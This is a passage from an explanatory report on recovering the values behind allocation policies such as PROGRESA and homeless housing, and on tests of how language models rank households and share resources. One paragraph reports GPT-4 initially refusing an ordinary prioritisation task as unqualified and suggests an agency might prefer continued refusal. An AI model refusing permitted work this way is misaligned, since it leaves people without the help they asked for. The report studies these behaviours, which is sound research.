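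With thousands of households, no set of weights will reproduce the observed order of every pair. The method therefore adds a random error to each household's value and chooses the weights that make the observed ranking most likely. With b at 1.5 and w at 1.3, the model gives this ranking a probability of about 12%, compared with 4% if the order were random.

The example works because we assume that, apart from what each of the four households gains, the agency cares only about differences in their size. Björkegren and colleagues need a similar assumption. For instance, they let the number of women aged 20 to 34 affect how much a household benefits, but not how much weight it gets. If every characteristic could affect the weight, weights alone could explain any ranking. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) proves a related result for machine-learning classifiers. For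 any set of decisions a classifier makes, some set of welfare weights makes those decisions optimal, with more weight on people who gain less. So finding weights that fit past decisions does not show that anybody held those values.

### What PROGRESA's ranking implied

PROGRESA paid families an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, if they made regular doctor's visits or sent their children to school. Staff ranked households in poor villages by a poverty score. To build the score, they first classed households as poor or not poor by income per person, then approximated that classification using characteristics such as occupation, language and housing materials.

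The government started the programme in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and made another 186 wait until 2000. Comparing the two groups, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that the cash raised household consumption by about 16% on average and cut illness among young children slightly, but hardly changed school attendance. Consumption rose much more in Indigenous households than in others.

The researchers then estimated the weights from the ranking of 7,767 households with children. They did the same for a revised score from 2003, and surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 about whom such a programme should favour. The figures below are natural logarithms, so zero means no difference and 0.1 means about 10% more.

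| Characteristic | Priority in 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 | Residents' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Each extra household member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

The 1999 score ranked indigenous households well above others because they benefited more, but the implied weight on their gains is about 16% lower. That weight becomes higher than the weight on other households' gains if the researchers measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or if they use only the list of who was eligible. The safer conclusion is that the ranking exaggerates how much the programme favoured indigenous households.

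The weights on outcomes are harder to interpret because families chose how to spend the cash. If the policy's objective reflected families' own choices, it would place value on the extra money but no additional weight on any particular use of it, so β would be zero for every outcome that families choose. The estimate for consumption is clearly above zero, so Björkegren and colleagues call the policy paternalistic. In VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), they suggest that its designers may have worried that parents spent too little on their children. But they also warn that a concern for need can appear in the estimates as a preference about consumption. This would happen if the designers cared about hardship that the survey didn't record, and the families suffering it also increased their consumption most.

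Children's health and schooling account for about 1% or less of the implied value, even though policy documents emphasised both. Officials may still have been sincere, because they also pursued those goals through the conditions attached to the cash, which the ranking doesn't capture. An objective recovered from a ranking describes only one part of a mechanism, and the designers may have left some of their goals to the other parts.

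Björkegren and colleagues describe the residents' values as similar to the programme's, which overstates the similarity. The 1999 policy gives gains to households with an educated head less than half the weight of gains to others, while residents give them only 6% less. The survey's estimate for income is too imprecise to show whether residents favour poorer households. Residents also give more weight than the policy does to children's health, and slightly more to indigenous households. They answered the survey more than 20 years after the original ranking, so some of the difference may reflect changing opinions.

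### What other values would have produced

The method also works in reverse, starting from a set of weights to show which households a policy would put first and what the average outcomes would be if the programme helped the same number of households. The first two columns of figures are again logarithms.

| Policy | Priority for indigenous households | Priority for higher income | Consumption compared with actual policy | School days missed per child | Sick days per child |
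|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 1999 ranking | 0.61 | −0.24 | – | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' values | 2.29 | −0.34 | +1.4% | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal weight for all households | 1.99 | −0.18 | +1.6% | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Only consumption matters | 2.37 | −0.38 | +1.6% | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Only schooling matters | −0.11 | 0.30 | −0.5% | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health matters | −0.02 | 0.18 | −0.9% | 0.172 | 0.600 |

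A planner who cared only about schooling would put richer families first, because the cash improved their children's attendance more. Many people who want both to help the poor and to keep children in school would probably not expect these aims to lead to opposite rankings.

The average outcomes differ much less than the rankings, partly because roughly six in seven households in the sample were eligible, so all six policies would help mostly the same families. But with one home for every ten applicants, a change in values could replace nearly everyone who gets a home.

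### What a ranking cannot reveal

The random error in the model absorbs occasional mistakes, but the method cannot distinguish a consistent mistake or a statistical shortcut from a value judgement. PROGRESA's staff used household characteristics to guess who was poor. If the income records were unreliable, it was sensible to treat a lack of schooling as further evidence of poverty. The estimates would then show a lower weight on educated people's welfare, even if nobody held that view.

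Legal and supply constraints cause similar trouble. If a city has few large flats, big families will wait longer, and the agency will appear from its records to value them less. Undocumented people in Los Angeles would appear to have almost no weight, because they can't get supportive housing. Vayanos and colleagues add that staff there matched each place to someone when it became available rather than holding it for a more vulnerable person, so past assignments partly reflect what was vacant that week. PROGRESA paid nearly the same amount to every household in the sample, but a housing agency may also pass over a household only because it would cost twice as much to house.

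A wrong estimate of benefit can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the second household in the invented ranking truly gains 5 in consumption instead of 3. With b still at 1.5, w must now lie between 0.85 and 1, so the agency appears to give large households less weight. If officials believed the gain was 3, the earlier range for w describes what they valued, while the new range describes what their policy did. Björkegren and colleagues suggest showing officials the new range so that they can correct the policy. This is good advice when the estimates come from a trial, but the St. Louis estimates are too uncertain to support much correction of this kind.

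Leaving a characteristic out of the model can also hide prejudice. If officials discriminate by race but the model includes only income, the discrimination may look like a preference about income. The researchers therefore recommend including characteristics that might be a source of bias, as well as those officials say they use.

### Copying the record

These problems get worse if a designer trains an AI allocator to reproduce past rankings. A perfect copy of PROGRESA's 1999 ranking would repeat every error in the poverty score. A test on past data wouldn't expose these errors, just as it wouldn't expose those in a forecast based on Singapore's old refusal rates.

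Training for accuracy also adds a value judgment. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that maximising accuracy amounts to maximising a welfare function that values every correct prediction equally. A copied ranking would lose no more accuracy by wrongly passing over Ana, who sleeps in her car, than by wrongly passing over Cara, who has a damp flat.

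Optimising the recovered weights is somewhat safer than copying the ranking, because people can read the weights and change them. An official who sees that the programme discounts the welfare of educated households by half can decide whether to keep the discount. But the weights still include any mistakes and constraints that the method counts as values.

The method is therefore more useful for auditing a ranking than for supplying an objective. It works on proposed rules as well as existing ones, so officials could have learned before adopting the 2003 score that it put less weight on low incomes. VoxDev's article suggests that outside groups could run such audits without the government's permission and present the results at public hearings. An agency could also audit an AI allocator's ranking this way before using it, if the agency had good estimates of who benefits.

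### Learning how a planner treats inequality

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, take a different approach. They assume that everyone's gains, or utilities, are already known, and try to learn how a decision-maker combines them. Their candidates are the weighted power means

M = (Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

where uᵢ is person i's utility, wᵢ is that person's weight, and p describes the attitude to inequality. When p is 1, M is the average. As p falls, the worst-off count for more, until only the lowest utility matters. (p plays the same role as 1 − λ in Atkinson's functions, which Waldinger used for Cambridge.)

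A few comparisons can narrow down p. Suppose two people have equal weight, and an official prefers utilities of 2 and 2 to utilities of 4 and 1. The two options tie when p is 0, so the official's p must be negative. Suppose she also prefers 3 and 1 to 1.5 and 1.5. Those two options tie when p is −1, so her p lies between −1 and 0.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove how much data this takes. If the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so going from 100 people to 10,000 only doubles it. If the system must also learn a weight for each person, the same increase in people multiplies the number of comparisons by about 200. An agency could limit that growth by setting weights for a few groups instead of for individuals.

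Pardeshi and colleagues tested an algorithm using utility estimates from a food-donation charity, where earlier researchers had modelled the preferences of 18 people involved, including donors and volunteers. However, they simulated the welfare judgments by choosing a p and a set of weights, then checked whether the algorithm could recover them. Its estimates improved with more data and less noise. It recovered p from comparisons less consistently when p was negative, perhaps because changing p makes less difference there. This matters for housing because negative values describe planners with a strong concern for the worst-off.

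The test doesn't show that real officials follow a power mean, and a housing agency would rarely know the utilities. Pardeshi and colleagues also suggest imitating successful decision-makers, and argue that a system restricted to power means is less likely to learn the wrong function. The restriction rules out some strange objectives but not prejudice, because a biased official's decisions can fit a power mean that puts low weights on the people she dislikes.

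### Asking policymakers to compare policies

Instead of using past decisions, Vayanos and colleagues' system shows a policymaker two housing policies at a time, described by their expected results, and asks which she prefers. Suppose one policy keeps 60% of people housed with a ten-point gap between racial groups, and another keeps 58% housed with a four-point gap. If she chooses the second, she accepts a two-point drop in the share of people housed to narrow the gap by six points. Narrowing the gap by one point is then worth at least a third of a point in the share housed to her.

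Each answer rules out some possible sets of weights. The system chooses questions that will help it recommend a good policy even if the answers are as uninformative as possible. It then recommends a policy that does well under all the remaining sets of weights, and it allows for some inconsistent answers. Surveys of this kind usually ask only about ten questions to avoid tiring people, so the choice of questions matters. In tests with simulated users, the policy recommended by the adaptive version had an average rank of 1.7 in the user's true order of preference, compared with 2.6 when the questions were random.

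For homelessness services, the researchers built candidate policies from the records of 22,165 single adults in 16 American communities. They described each policy by 17 attributes: the share of people still housed after a year, two measures of how simple the rules are, and 14 measures of fairness across race, gender and age.

Unlike learning from past decisions, this approach lets a policymaker choose a policy that her agency has never tried, so old habits and shortages aren't mistaken for her values. But she still relies on estimates of what each policy would do, and her answers can't reveal a concern for anything missing from the 17 attributes, such as how people are treated while they wait. Someone also has to choose whom to ask. The Los Angeles policymakers Johnston and colleagues interviewed disagreed about which kind of equality mattered, and better questions wouldn't resolve that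 disagreement.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

All these methods assume that people have fairly stable values to discover. The best evidence on this assumption comes from studies of kidney allocation, which ask people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two experiments with 30 and 82 participants, who made such choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

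Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons between patients. The patients differed in eight ways, including years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained, number of children and past violent crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the trade-offs were difficult.

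Pardeshi and colleagues' results suggest that if the errors were random, a learner would need roughly 1.3 to 2.8 times as many comparisons as it would with perfectly consistent answers, which would be tolerable. But errors concentrated in hard cases do more damage, because that is where an agency most needs guidance.

Some people's priorities also seemed to shift. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because 60 answers are not many for estimating eight weights. Models trained on people's own answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were least stable on both measures than for the 147 most stable. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also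 grew with time since training.

A person's later answer may be better than their first. In the interview study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's children should matter after the interviewer asked for their reasons. An AI allocator should probably follow their later view. If someone begins to ignore most of the patient's characteristics because she is tired, it should probably follow her earlier view. Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied on fewer characteristics over time, but their choices alone could not show whether they were tired or had worked out what they cared about.

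These participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over a couple of weeks. Housing officials might be more consistent because they know the subject, or less so because budgets and politics change. Most of the 1,410 people who started Keswani and colleagues' study failed an attention check or completed too few sessions to be included, and those who remained may have been unusually careful. An agency that wants to learn its officials' values could repeat some comparisons a few weeks later and ask for an explanation whenever an answer changes. Where officials' answers conflict with their earlier ones, the agency could set the rule by open discussion instead of averaging the answers.

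## Language models asked to rank households and divide resources

An agency could give its files to a language model and ask which households should come first, instead of inferring weights from old decisions. The model would almost always give an answer, but the agency might not know what objective that answer served. A bad answer can come from three faults, and each needs its own test.

| Fault | Example | Test |
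|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | The model puts Ana ahead of Ben on Monday and behind him on Tuesday | Repeat the same comparisons, swap the order of the files and count the contradictions |
| A consistent objective that nobody chose | The model always favours Ben because a home would help him most, but the agency never decided to put benefit before need | Use cases in which different objectives favour different people, and compare the answers with the agency's written policy |
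| A misread instruction | The agency asks for the neediest person and gets Cara, because the model treats years waited as need | State an objective whose right answer is already known, and check the result |

A model can pass one test and fail another. If it puts Cara first every time, it is perfectly consistent.

### Ten pairs of households

*Street-Level AI* reports two experiments. The first reused ten pairs of household profiles that Kube and colleagues had shown to members of the public. One household in each pair would get transitional housing, and the other would get emergency shelter, which is less intensive and less scarce. The researchers put each pair to eight language models, ten times in each of four conditions:

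- the model saw only household details, such as income, disability and number of children
- it saw only a prediction of each household's risk of returning to homelessness
- it saw both the details and the prediction
- it saw the details and had to make its own prediction before choosing

When the models were given only predictions, each applied much the same rule to every pair of households. Seven of them favoured the household with the lower risk of returning, and GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always favoured the one with the higher risk. An agency that switched models could therefore have reversed its policy without changing the prompt.

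Given only household details, the models chose the lower-risk household in some pairs and the higher-risk one in others, but mostly repeated their choice when shown the same pair again. Adding the predictions moved most models towards the rule they had followed when given only predictions. Asking a model to make its own prediction before choosing made little difference, whereas making predictions had shifted about a third of human participants towards lower-risk households.

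The researchers call a preference for the lower-risk household "outcome-oriented". That label can cover two objectives, choosing the household with the lowest risk or choosing the one that gains the most. In the earlier example with one home, Cara had the lowest risk but Ben gained the most.

The researchers told the models that providers decide "based on household need and available resources", then asked which household to prioritise. They did not specify whether to favour need or benefit, so the models' choices can't show whether they would have followed an instruction to favour either. GPT-4 at first refused on the grounds that it wasn't qualified. The researchers kept asking until it chose, but an agency might prefer that it keep refusing.

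### Ranking 1,584 households

The second experiment used real assessments from St. Louis, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Each assessment recorded a household's answers to a version of the VI-SPDAT, the survey that Los Angeles used. The records were confidential, so the researchers used two small open models that they could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. These have about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.

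Language models are unreliable at ordering a long list in one go, so the researchers asked them to compare two households at a time. They covered about 40% of all possible pairs, or roughly 21,000 comparisons for the single adults and 97,000 for the families. They then combined the answers with a method called Rank Centrality, which ranks households by how much time a person would spend at each one if they kept moving from one household to another that beat it. Beating a household that usually wins therefore counts for more than beating one that usually loses.

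The researchers did all this twice with each model. In the table, 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Group | Llama, run 1 with run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 with run 2 | Llama with VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

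Each run sampled its own pairs, which probably explains some of the disagreement. But each single adult appeared in about 130 comparisons per run, so a judge with steady views should have produced two fairly similar lists. The reasons behind the rankings also seemed to change. For families, the most influential answer in one Llama run was "couch-hopping", which is roughly Ben's situation, and in the other it was living in a car, which is roughly Ana's. Unanswered questions also influenced the rankings.

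The models' weak agreement with the VI-SPDAT counts less against them because in Los Angeles that survey predicted harm barely better than chance. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the researchers treated the household a model chose as the one it judged more vulnerable, but the prompt had asked which to prioritise for transitional housing. A model that favoured households with good prospects would tend to rank against a vulnerability score, as Llama did slightly in all six comparisons. A second official score used in St. Louis, which measures medical frailty, also had almost no relation to the models' rankings.

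The researchers checked whether the rankings predicted who got intensive services. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT had an AUC of about 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.51 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 0.50 and 0.57. No ranking could have predicted placements very well, because placements depended partly on which homes were vacant.

The inconsistency between runs is the strongest finding because it doesn't depend on any outside standard of who should come first. But it comes from two models that are far behind the leading ones of late 2026, so it is weak evidence of how consistent those would be. It is more relevant to an agency that can't send its files to an outside company and has to run a small model itself.

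### Circles and unstable lists

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, the same team (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studied these households again and distinguished contradictions within one run from disagreement between runs.

Suppose a model prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Cara, and Cara to Ana. No ranking can satisfy all three judgments. A measure from 1940 counts such circles:

ζ = 1 − (number of circles) / (largest possible number of circles)

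Thirty households form 4,060 groups of three, and at most 1,120 of those groups can be circles. A model that produces 280 circles has a ζ of 0.75. Coin flips would produce about 1,015 circles, for a ζ of about 0.09.

The researchers compare two runs using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A model can score well on ζ but badly on τ. If it made up a random order for each run and stuck to it throughout that run, ζ would be 1 and τ would be about 0.

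They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the three groups of households and on emergency-room patients. Llama produced the fewest circles in all four datasets. Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run in all four, but it produced the most circles in three. An agency that tested only for stability or only for circles could therefore pick the wrong model for its purposes.

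Pokharel and colleagues suggest starting by comparing every pair among 30 households, 435 comparisons in all. If ζ is low, the judgments conflict with one another, and collecting more of them won't help. If ζ is high but the rankings change between runs, they advise collecting more comparisons. That advice would fail for the model that produces a different order in each run, so an agency should also repeat some comparisons in a separate run.

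No one appears to have published a repeat of the household rankings with a leading 2026 model. Tests of newer models use much shorter cases, to which many models give very uniform answers. This uniformity makes the second fault, an objective that nobody chose, easier to see.

### Steady answers to an unsettled question

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models cases in which two patients needed the same kidney. One patient had no history of harmful behaviour, while the other had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. The researchers tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study.

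About 68% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, 3% gave it to the other patient, and the rest chose at random. Most of the models chose at random nearly every time. Models with extended reasoning favoured the patient without the habit in 9% of answers, compared with 25% for models without extended reasoning.

The models rated the other patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale compared with 4.42 for people. But they rated it much more unfair to let the behaviour decide who got the kidney (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people). Most of the models that rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random acknowledged the responsibility in their written reasoning but set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

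Many people would agree with the models' choices, and Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that the human majority is right. But an agency may not realise it has left a policy question to the model. A housing agency might face the same question when one applicant lost his home over drug use and another lost hers in a fire. A different model could also give the opposite answer. Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, so it would pass a consistency test as easily as the models that drew lots.

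An agency can find such an objective by using pairs of cases that differ in only one respect, as this experiment did. Making the model more consistent wouldn't help, because it is already consistent.

The wording of the question can also determine the objective. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues had models play one of four pirates sharing ten items. Some prompts asked whether the pirate's share was acceptable, and others whether the pirate wanted to swap with someone else. The researchers examined the written reasoning of three models. When these models could see only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total. When they could see every share and could swap, they mostly considered what they would gain, unless they already had the share they liked best.

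These models were judging their own shares, not deciding between other people, so they provide only indirect evidence about housing allocation. Still, a model might well apply different standards when asked "Is flat Y acceptable for Ben?" and "Should Ben or Cara get flat Y?"

The newest model tested, GPT-5.6-Terra, was less sensitive to the wording than people. People judged 73% of shares fair when asked whether the shares were acceptable and 31% when offered a swap, while the model judged 30% and 26% fair. But it matched individual people's answers only 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model. Han and colleagues find that advanced models nearly always accept a division in which nobody prefers another person's share, and almost never accept one that only comes close. With two flats and three applicants, somebody will always prefer another person's share,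 so a rule that strict would reject every allocation.

### What the models treat as fair

The instruction "divide these fairly" can have several right answers. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with two people and three items. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | Argument for it |
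|---|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | Both are equally well off |
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 and 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The worse-off person has as much as possible |
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | The total is as large as possible |

The equal division leaves item 2 unused and makes both people worse off than the division in the second row. People still often choose equality. Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems from an earlier study of human choices and asked four models from 2024 for the fairest division, putting each problem to each model 100 times. In one problem, 33% of people chose the perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers and the other models never did. Another problem included some money to share out, and 55% of people used the money to make everyone exactly equal. GPT-4o did this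 8% of the time.

When the models had to pick from a list of ready-made divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose it too. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B still hardly ever did. So when GPT-4o and Claude made their own divisions, they may have failed to find an equal one rather than given equality little weight. The models' explanations support this, since they show that the models often assigned items one at a time to whoever valued them most and made errors in comparing values.

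This suggests a more precise way to test whether a model has misread an agency's objective. The agency states the objective, asks the model to produce an allocation, and separately asks it to pick one from a list. If the model picks the right allocation but can't produce it, it probably understood the objective but couldn't find the allocation that meets it, a task an ordinary optimiser could do instead. If it picks the wrong one, it may have misunderstood the objective or ignored it.

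### Sharing out work over a hundred rounds

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models allocate work repeatedly. A model plays the mayor of a small town with 12 workers, which are smaller language models of varying ability. The mayor assigns about 100 maths and research questions, one at a time. Each assignment counts as a benefit to the worker, which earns a commission even for a wrong answer. After each assignment, the mayor sees every worker's record, the return so far and how unequally the work has been shared.

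The return is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. Inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one worker gets them all. It equals the average gap between two workers, counting every ordered pair and each worker paired with themselves, divided by twice the average number of tasks. If three workers get 6, 3 and 0 tasks, the average gap is 24/9, the average number of tasks is 3, and the Gini coefficient is about 0.44. The overall score is

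(1 − Gini) × return

Shi and colleagues compared 20 models against simple rules. The scores below are averages over 63 sets of tasks, so they don't exactly equal the product of the other two columns.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: workers with the highest returns | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
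| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Both simple rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian, meaning they put total output ahead of equality. The models did divide work much less equally than random choice would, but a competent utilitarian would have come much closer to the second rule's return of 122. Part of the shortfall arose because many low-scoring models relied heavily on the workers' initial test scores even after they had results from the workers' actual performance, which looks more like poor judgment than a preference for output.

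The prompt instructed the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" but did not specify how to weigh the two. In the scoring, doubling the return makes up for halving equality, but the model was not given this trade-off. A low score can therefore mean that a model allocated badly or that it struck a different balance, which the instruction allowed.

Small changes to the prompt shifted that balance. When the researchers threatened penalties for inequality, Claude Sonnet 4's equality score rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and its return fell from 72 to 53. Limiting models to a one-sentence explanation made most of them share work less equally, while returns rose for some and fell for others. An agency that leaves the weights out of its prompt may therefore set them by accident, through the prompt's tone or a limit on the length of the response.

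The benchmark also treats all workers as equally deserving. Its equality score would give Ana and Cara the same claim to a home.

### Letting the model write the objective

A language model can turn an official's instruction into a formula and leave the allocation to an optimiser. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, using a simulation based on ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Some women stop listening, and ARMMAN has too few health workers to phone them all.

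The optimiser selects which women to call. It uses a restless bandit, a model in which each woman may start or stop listening whether or not anyone phones her. The optimiser's objective, or reward function, gives points for each woman who is listening. Earlier systems of this kind cut the loss of listeners by about 30% in real use, but changing their priorities took expert work.

In the new system, an official types an instruction, such as a request to favour a particular age group. The language model, Gemini Pro, writes several possible reward functions as code. The optimiser learns a calling policy for each, and a simulation shows what share of all listening came from each age, income and education group. Gemini then picks the reward function whose results best fit the instruction and uses it as an example when writing the next batch.

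This makes two of the faults easier to detect. Officials can read the code to see which groups get extra points, and they can enter the same instruction several times to see whether the code changes. To test for misreading, Behari and colleagues checked whether the code used the characteristics that the instruction called for. They also scored the final policies against a reference objective that the system hadn't seen, and they report that the system came close to human-level performance.

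The system has two weaknesses, though. The same model interprets the instruction and judges the results, so a misreading could go uncorrected in every round. The simulation also reports each group's share of the listening, which can rise even when the programme gets worse. Suppose 300 of 1,000 listeners are older mothers, or 30%. A policy that raises their number to 320 but cuts the other listeners from 700 to 400 increases their share to 44%. If Gemini chose that policy because of the higher share, that would be a specification failure.

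Conflicting instructions are harder. Suppose an official asks the system to favour older mothers and poor mothers, and there is time for one more call. A call would raise an older, better-off woman's chance of listening by 30 percentage points and a younger, poor woman's by 20. If the code gives 2 points for a listener in either group, the calls are worth 0.6 and 0.4 points, so the older woman gets the call. If the code instead gives 4 points for a poor listener, the younger woman's call is worth 0.8 points and she gets it. Both versions follow the instruction, so the language model chooses between them, and the extra points it gives poor listeners act as a welfare weight.

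In Behari and colleagues' system, the language model makes that choice when it picks the result that fits best. Officials could make it themselves by deciding beforehand how to combine the two aims. Suppose one reward function raises listening by 9 points among older mothers and 1 point among poor mothers, and another raises it by 5 and 4 points. If officials decided to maximize the total gain, they would choose the first function (10 points against 9). If they decided to maximize the smaller of the two gains, they would choose the second (4 points against 1). The language model could still write the code, and the agency would use the officials' rule to choose which version to run.
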